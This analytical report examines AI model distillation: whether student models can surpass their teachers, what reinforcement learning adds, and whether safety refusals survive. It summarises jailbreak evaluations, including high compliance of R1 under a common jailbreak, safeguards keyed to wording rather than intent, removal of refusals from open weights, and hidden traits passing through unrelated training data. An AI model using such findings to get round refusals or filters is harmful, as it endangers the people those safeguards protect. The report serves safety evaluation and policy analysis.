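A developer such as Moonshot could run the decisive experiment by fine-tuning three copies of one pretrained model, each with the same budget. The first would train on answers from Claude or GPT, the second on answers from open-weight models, and the third on examples from human experts and its own correct attempts. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning and the same private tests.

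The difference between the copy that learned from a closed model and the one that learned from an open model would measure the value of access to Claude or GPT, which safeguards can take away. The difference between the copy with the closed teacher and the one with no outside teacher would measure the value of distillation as a whole. At its recent pace, the frontier gains one ECI point about every 26 days. A 7-point loss would therefore equal about six months of progress and largely support the joint advisory, while a 1-point loss would support Lambert.

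Any estimate of distillation's contribution has to account for the reinforcement learning at the end of training, which could either erase the head start a model gets from its teacher or build on it. DeepSeek's published comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning doesn't show which happens, because the company didn't train any one model with both methods.

Open-weight teachers complicate the experiment because they may have been trained on Claude's outputs themselves. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best of them are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers, and that it is becoming harder to tell which models were distilled from which. American developers use them too. Thinking Machines generated early post-training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into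 Fable-level territory* (2026). If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's outputs, then Claude probably influenced Inkling indirectly, but few people would credit Anthropic with Thinking Machines' progress.

Followers have probably run small versions of this experiment already, since developers normally test candidate data before a large training run. They could publish the results, along with the share of their post-training data that came from each teacher. DeepSeek has disclosed more than most, but its statement about synthetic data covers only pretraining, not the fine-tuning examples that R1 reused from V3. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes the company as saying it licenses data from third parties, who could have produced it with any model.

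Even if their rivals disclose nothing, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the dates on which they cut off each company and how many tokens it had been collecting until then. Researchers could then compare each company's progress before and after its cut-off with that of companies that had kept their access. This would work best if the cut-offs came at different times, and before the new compute rule affected everyone at once.

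## Can a student model surpass its teacher?

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly can't be better than it, so developers who could only copy the leading models could never take the lead. But students have beaten their teachers in many experiments, usually because the developers combined the teacher's answers with something else, such as other teachers' answers or an automatic check.

### Why imitation has a ceiling

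If a teacher model always gives the wrong year for a certain treaty, its student is trained to give the same wrong year, and nothing in the data marks it as an error.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a proof. Suppose k teachers answer questions equally often, and a student learns to reproduce their answers perfectly. The probability it gives each answer is the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected score, R, is also an average:

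R(student) = [R(teacher 1) + … + R(teacher k)] / k ≤ R(best teacher)

With a single teacher, the two scores are equal. The proof assumes unlimited data and a student that can learn any pattern, so real students usually do worse. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared distilled students in three model families with same-size models trained without a teacher. Every student predicted web text better than its undistilled counterpart but worse than its teacher. Distillation closed between about a sixth and almost nine-tenths of the gap between the undistilled model and the teacher.

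In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

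Results were worse on tests of knowledge and coding. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The student had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time and the student 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test raised the score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model would help more than further imitation, and that the teacher's abilities set a rough upper limit on the student's.

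Later work with reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, overturned part of this conclusion. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student still scored below R1 on the AIME maths problems, but only by about seven points. It had a stronger base model than the 2023 students and over 25 times as much text from its teacher. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student could solve problems that its base model couldn't solve even with many attempts, so it had learned more than style. But the Shanghai Jiao Tong student's lower scores on factual questions suggest that facts remained hard to transfer.

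### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single teacher.

A student trained on all three teachers can reproduce this vote without an explicit count. Where two teachers answer yes and one answers no, the student learns to answer yes with a probability of two-thirds. If it samples its answers with these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, consistent with the proof. At a temperature close to zero, it always gives its most likely answer, which is the majority answer, and is right 78.4% of the time.

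The gain shrinks if the teachers make the same mistakes. Suppose they are all right or all wrong together on some share of the questions, and their errors are independent on the rest. That share then equals the correlation between any two teachers' errors.

| Correlation between the teachers' errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

Adding teachers helps less when their errors are correlated. Five teachers with independent errors would reach 83.7%, but five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would reach only 76.8%.

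Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players rated below a chosen limit. Near zero temperature, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. They passed their limits only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the model avoided blunders that individual players make. The model with a limit of 1,500 didn't pass it, probably because stronger players' moves are less varied, which leaves fewer individual errors to average out. The researchers add that removing errors this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

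Followers use several teachers, as Moonshot allegedly did. But frontier models learn from many of the same web pages, and increasingly from text by other models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A student can also average out a single teacher's random errors, but the teacher's owner can get the same improvement by lowering the teacher's sampling temperature.

Using teachers with different strengths is more promising. Suppose one solves 80% of maths problems and 50% of programming problems, and another solves 50% and 80%. A student that learned maths only from the first and programming only from the second could approach 80% on both, while each teacher averages 65%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection and finds that it works if each teacher mostly answers questions within its own expertise. A follower can arrange this by first testing what each teacher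 is good at. DeepSeek did something similar when it merged its own specialist models into V4. The taxonomy doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the teachers has, which a follower would need to do to move beyond existing capabilities.

### Students with the same or a stronger starting point

A student can beat a teacher with an identical design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained an untrained copy of the same network to match the first one's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, the student's error rate was 16.69%, compared with 17.69% for the teacher, although the student never saw the correct labels. Students also beat their teachers at three other network sizes. On an easier set of pictures, the students at the two largest sizes did slightly worse than their teachers.

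This is not clear evidence that imitation alone can surpass a teacher, because the teachers had classified nearly all the training pictures correctly. Their outputs therefore included the right answers, along with information about which categories resemble each other. In the same study, small language models were much further from predicting their training text perfectly, and students beat their teachers only when they also trained on the real text. The gains levelled off after a few generations. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that combining three successive generations worked less well than combining networks trained independently. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which a rival can't get from Claude or GPT.

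A student with a stronger base model than its teacher can gain much more. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a small model labelled examples and a large model learned from those labels. The researchers also trained the large model on the correct labels, to see how well it could do. They then calculated

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher).

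If a teacher scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and its own best score. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years before GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

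The large model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. But the model also copied some of the teacher's errors, increasingly as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

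This is of limited use to a follower without much compute, because pretraining a better base model than the teacher's takes a lot of it. But a follower that already has a strong base model may be able to learn from a weaker teacher if it loses access to the best ones.

### Checking the answers

An automatic check can identify the teacher's wrong answers, which imitation alone cannot do. Suppose a teacher solves certain problems on 30% of its attempts. If a follower requests eight answers to each problem, at least one will be right for 94% of the problems. The follower can discard the wrong answers and train the student on the rest. The student may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does.

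Checking the student's final answers can also show when to trust the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. *Dr. OPD* (2026) adds a check of the final answer and uses the result to decide which of the teacher's signals the student should follow more closely. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 35.0 on maths tests, higher than its 4-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored well below the teacher.

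*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports a similar result for a different refinement of on-policy distillation. Its 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher, while a student trained with the ordinary method again scored below the teacher. But the teacher uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure the student was the larger model. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), which builds the teacher from the student's own model, students passed their teachers in three of four model families, with scores such as 36.2 against 35.3 in maths, and 59.3 against 57.2.

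These wins are limited to subjects where answers are easy to check, and the methods again need the teacher's probabilities. Filtering finished answers needs only text, so it works with any teacher.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends only on whether the student's output passes a check, so the teacher's ability doesn't formally limit the student's. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

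Yue and colleagues started the dispute in April 2025 with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on a share p of its attempts has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

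The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, by contrast, outperformed its base model however many attempts they were allowed. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning makes existing ones more reliable. If so, a follower would need a teacher or better pretraining to gain new ways of reasoning.

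*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The model could still learn from these problems because the training rule made wrong attempts less likely.

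*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. A follower that trains its student on a teacher's solutions may therefore gain more from reinforcement learning on new problems.

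Some researchers remain sceptical. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of exploration, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already find. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work by Liu and others in which much longer training kept the trained model ahead of its base model. The replies show that a falling pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their results may not apply to companies that spend most of their compute on reinforcement learning.

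The dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new matters less than it seems when comparing a student with its teacher, because most tests count a single attempt. Suppose the teacher solves a problem half the time and the student solves it one time in 50. Reinforcement learning could raise the student's rate to 90%, above the teacher's, without giving it any new ability.

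### Alleged copies and their originals

In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that models distilled from American ones "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it also said that the copies perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. This fits the evidence that followers look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

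The next day Lebovic (2026) replied, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true. Lebovic compared Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on ten hacking scenarios, and GLM-5.1 did better overall. In each scenario, the model had to find and exploit a real vulnerability without help. The vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank, weren't public, so Z.ai could hardly have tuned its model to them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat it too, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat it in some scenarios.

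Ten scenarios in one field are a narrow basis for comparing two models, and Lebovic doesn't present the small Qwen model as a replacement for Opus. If Opus refused any of the tasks, its score understates its ability. There is also no public proof that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6. But a student could plausibly surpass its teacher at hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't, which makes hacking suitable for reinforcement learning. The results are enough to refute the claim that a distilled model must be worse than its teacher at everything, though the White House may still be right about overall performance.

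Lambert argues in his Interconnects essay that distillation doesn't prevent Chinese models from ever passing the American frontier, though he considers it unlikely that they will. He compares them to Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. Lambert thinks this was around Sonnet 3.5 and attributes much of it to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. The comparison is favourable to followers, though, because Anthropic owned both models and could use the teacher's full probabilities and unreleased versions of Opus, neither of which is available to a rival buying answers.

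By November the official description of Chinese models had become more favorable. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) credits them with "near-frontier performance" but argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both claims can be true, since a model's quality doesn't depend on whether its developer copied or invented the methods behind it.

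### Passing a teacher and passing the frontier

GLM-5.1 surpassed its alleged teacher, but within a few weeks of its release, two newer American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, outperformed it on Lebovic's tests.

Moonshot's models are a similar case. Kimi K3 beat its alleged teacher, Claude Fable 5, on only about a third of the benchmarks that Moonshot published. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 three months later, but by then Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1.

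A simple formula shows how far a student has to surpass its teacher to reach the frontier. If the teacher was the best model when it came out, then

student's distance behind the frontier = frontier's speed × delay − student's margin over its teacher,

where the delay runs from the teacher's release to the student's. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a delay of four months costs the follower 4.7 points. A student that beats its teacher by 2 points would still be 2.7 points behind, or a little over two months. If the follower repeats this with every new teacher, the gap stays the same. To lead, it would have to beat each teacher by more than 4.7 points or release its student much sooner.

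The leader can also filter answers and run reinforcement learning, and it has more compute and a better starting model. This supports Epoch AI's view that only a follower's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking the leader. A follower that took the lead would no longer have a stronger teacher to learn from.

Many customers don't need the best model. In July, AFP reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. And if GLM-5.1 can break into a bank's accounts, it is a threat to the bank even though Opus 4.7 is better at such attacks.

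## Do safeguards survive distillation?

A teacher model's safeguards mostly don't carry over to its student. A rival that trains a model on Claude's programming answers gives it some of Claude's programming skill, but little of Claude's tendency to refuse to write malware. The rival can still add safeguards, and much of the safety gap between American and Chinese models seems to depend on how thoroughly their developers do this.

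Developers protect a model mainly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters on their servers that check prompts and answers. A student model can imitate refusals, because they are text, but it can't acquire the filters.

### Three different claims

The idea that distillation removes safeguards combines three claims, and only two of them are about training.

**The student never acquires the teacher's refusals.** Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce

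loss = −Σ log p_student(answer | prompt),

where the sum covers only the prompts the follower has collected. If those are all about maths and coding, the sum contains nothing about how to respond to a request for help with a nerve agent. A follower has little reason to send the teacher such requests. If the teacher refuses a harmless question by mistake, the follower will probably throw that answer away. The student's response to a dangerous request then depends mostly on the rest of its training.

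**Fine-tuning weakens safeguards the student already had.** Suppose the follower starts with an open-weight model whose developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals depend on many of the same parameters as its other behaviour. Fine-tuning on maths changes those parameters, and no example in the data corrects the model if it begins to refuse less. Every example also trains it to do what the user asked. Fine-tuning on answers written by people could weaken refusals just as easily, so this is a risk of fine-tuning in general.

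**Open release lets anyone remove the remaining safeguards.** A person who downloads an open-weight model, distilled or not, doesn't get the filters on the developer's servers and can alter the parameters that produce refusals. CAISI notes that users can remove refusal behaviour from these models, so its tests, which use only prompts, show the minimum risk of misuse.

### What happened to R1's students

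DeepSeek's R1 students are a good test of the first two claims because outsiders can examine the teacher, the students and the models the students started from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that R1's training included a reinforcement learning stage with a separate reward model for safety. The students only learned to reproduce R1's answers, and DeepSeek documents no safety training for them.

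*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3, the safety-trained Meta model it started from. The researchers sent both models harmful requests and, in most tests, had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Student | R1 (teacher) |
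|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break regulations or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Abuse of a tool for running code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on all four tests. On two of them it also did worse than R1, so it can't simply have copied R1's level of caution. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged Llama 3.3's existing safeguards, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret the result. But those safeguards were already weak on some of these tests. By comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model, gave safe responses in 95% of the phishing conversations.

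When both models answered the same harmful question, automatic scorers also rated the student's answers as more helpful. But the student fully or partly refused more harmless requests than Llama 3.3 did, at 5.2% of a set of 250 against 3.2%.

Training a model to reason may contribute to the loss of safeguards, whether or not the model is distilled. DeepSeek's V3 responded safely in 82.2% of the code tests. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 49.6%, a slightly larger drop than the student's. But R1 was safer than V3 on the broad test of regulations and policies.

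A second study gave a less clear result. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested all six R1 students in Chinese. They used multiple-choice questions about risky content and questions that a model should refuse. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the comparison model and the second is for the student.

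| Student | Recognises risky content (%) | Refuses risky questions (%) | Gives harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
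| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Four of the six students were worse at recognising risky content and all six were worse at recognising discrimination, but the average rate of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The 70-billion-parameter student, which Zhou and colleagues found less safe across the board, refused more often in this study and gave half as many harmful answers. The two studies test different risks. Much of the Chinese test is about discrimination, values and people's rights, while three of Zhou and colleagues' four tests are about cybercrime.

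The China Unicom table also isn't a before-and-after comparison for every model. It compares the students with "Instruct" versions, which Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the plain Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the starting points for two of the students. For those two, the table shows how DeepSeek's fine-tuning differs from Alibaba's or Meta's, rather than which safeguards it removed. The 70-billion-parameter student is the clearest test of whether fine-tuning weakens existing safeguards, and the two studies report conflicting results for it.

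*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) indirectly supports the claim that students fail to acquire safeguards. It studied teachers trained not to rely on misleading patterns in their data. Ordinary distillation didn't consistently pass on this resistance, and many students relied on the patterns more than their teachers did. The resistance transferred best when the teacher and student were similar in size. Refusing a request differs from ignoring a misleading pattern, but in both cases a student can learn the task without the correction.

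Restoring safeguards took fairly little data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples, a sixteenth of the number DeepSeek had used to make the students. They mixed safety examples with worked reasoning to preserve the models' other abilities. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18%, with no notable loss in maths, science or coding. A developer that wants an ordinary level of refusals in a distilled model can evidently get it, though this doesn't show that the new safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

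### Why DeepSeek failed CAISI's test

The best-known figure on the safety of Chinese models comes from a CAISI evaluation published in September 2025. Researchers sent overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the requests included phishing and malware, and CAISI ran the models' weights locally. Any filters on DeepSeek's own service therefore could not have affected its result.

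Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which also accuses Chinese companies of distillation, cites this figure, but it is poor evidence that distillation removes safeguards. DeepSeek built R1 from its own base model, which had no trained refusals to lose. DeepSeek may have used other models' answers, but it also had its own safety stage, which produced a model that a common jailbreak could defeat.

In early 2025, researchers at the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on the original R1, and all of them succeeded. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", as SecurityWeek reported. In the same test, 26% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% against the other models. Because those rates vary so widely, a high failure rate doesn't point to distillation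 in particular. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead blames a drive to produce competitive models as fast as possible. It attributes that drive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the Party's role is harder to establish than the haste.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working attack, using 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table's figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), except for the American models' ExploitBench average of 76.2%, which comes from *China's Kimi K3 well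 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into complete attacks, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, but it was far less capable than the American models. It completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would usually be harder.

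CAISI ran the American models with their filters switched off, as in its other tests of ability. In practice, a criminal might find K3 more useful than a more capable model that blocks the request.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on safeguards, although Z.ai is also suspected of distilling Claude. In July CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaking also often made its answers less detailed. If Z.ai did distill Claude, this result suggests that distillation doesn't inevitably leave a model without refusals.

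But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to develop attacks but included no stated malicious aim. Its safeguards apparently respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could be used for. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. In these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on and added none to the Chinese models, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters. Some of the difference therefore comes from open release rather than from training.

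### Does a cautious teacher leave gaps?

Safeguards on the teacher might also make the student less dangerous. A model that refuses to write cyberattacks gives a rival few examples to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's low hacking scores. Moonshot allegedly trained K3 on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. K3 could therefore have learned a great deal from Claude about programming and agent work but little about writing exploits.

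This is plausible, but GLM-5.2 is evidence against it as a general rule. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking, while its overall ability matched that of a model six months older. If the teachers' filters had left a gap in GLM-5.2's hacking skills, it should have been further behind in hacking than in other subjects. GLM-5.1 had already beaten its alleged teacher in Lebovic's hacking scenarios.

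Any gap in K3 appears not to have lasted. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3, and the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training. In Moonshot's tests on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, K3 could exploit 33.3% of the flaws, while a version of K3.1 Pro could exploit 90.5% by the end of the extra training.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed the increase in the model's hacking skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot might also have collected useful examples from a teacher model, but its explanation doesn't require one. A model can learn to write exploits through reinforcement learning even if its teacher always refuses to write them.

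Before releasing the model's weights, Moonshot tried to limit this ability by removing security-related data from reinforcement learning and an earlier stage of training, while keeping general coding tasks. The released model solved 81% of the same tests. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

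The filtering undid only about a sixth of the increase since K3. These scores count a success in any of three attempts, which makes the effect look smaller than it would on a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, which is still much better than K3. General programming skill seems to supply most of what a model needs to write exploits, so a follower would find it difficult to keep that skill without also keeping the ability to write exploits.

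Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to expand what AI can do in cyberattacks. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The comparison comes from Moonshot's own test, but few developers publish results with and without filtering.

### Can traits pass through unrelated data?

A student model can sometimes pick up traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. This effect, called subliminal learning, might in principle carry a teacher's caution into a student trained only on the teacher's maths answers, but it might also carry over a dangerous flaw.

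*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud and others found subliminal learning in 2025. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

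The standard explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. Suppose a little training then changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. For any prompt, this changes its output by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a small step towards matching that output, its own parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

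Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, or at least not in the opposite direction, even if the prompt has nothing to do with cats. The same calculation doesn't apply if the student starts with different parameters, because Δ doesn't mean the same thing for that student. A rival doesn't have the base models behind Claude or GPT, so this mechanism mostly doesn't apply to models it distils from them. It is more relevant to a company that distils its own models.

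The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Qwen model, with wolves as the animal, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The student's rate of answering "wolf" rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but this depended on the test beginning with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Without any such instructions, the rate was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

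Other work gives more reason for concern. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and others in which biases passed between different model families through examples of concise answers. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases in the data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a teacher's hidden trait showed up about four times as strongly, on its measure, in a student trained on 60,000 examples as in one trained on 10,000. Companies that distil on a large scale use far more than that. So an American model's biases might reach a Chinese student unnoticed, but these experiments give no reason to expect that the student would also reliably refuse dangerous requests.

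### How much depends on the developer?

Distillation accounts for some of the safety gap, but the developer's choices probably account for more. The R1 students show that a developer can lose safeguards by training only on answers. The China Unicom experiment shows that a developer can do more than that, and GLM-5.2 shows that a company suspected of distilling can release a model that usually refuses openly malicious requests. The amount of distillation also doesn't closely match the safety results. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek took far less from Claude than Moonshot did, yet DeepSeek's models produced the worst known results. The tests and dates differ too much for a proper ranking.

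Chinese developers also restrict their models on political topics. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, complied with 94% of malicious requests. Some of the political bias may come from Chinese training text rather than deliberate training. But if DeepSeek used Claude to help steer its models away from sensitive topics, as Anthropic alleges, it used distillation to add a restriction it wanted.

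Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on leading Chinese developers, says in its paper that only three of 13 had published any safety test results as of last year, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A developer can run tests without publishing the results, but the figures are consistent with most of the 13 giving safety less attention.

Distillation can make this neglect more dangerous by giving a follower new abilities before it has built safeguards for them. A follower that catches up by other means would have the same problem, and so would a careful one that releases its weights, because people who download the model can remove its refusals. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, since a downloader has to teach the model the missing skill, but Moonshot's attempt at filtering still left a model that could exploit four out of five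 flaws in its test.

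## How does distillation compare with theft, open release and independent research?

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but not its parameters or its developer's training methods. A rival can get the parameters by stealing them or by downloading an open-weight model. It can get the methods by stealing them, hiring people who know them, reading papers, or working them out for itself. The entries below are rough judgements.

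| Channel | What passes | How complete | Time | Compute still needed | Can the source stop or reverse it? | Help with the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Behaviour | Partial, better for skills than for facts | Weeks to months | To train and run a student | Can cut off access, can't take answers back | Some, as reusable training data |
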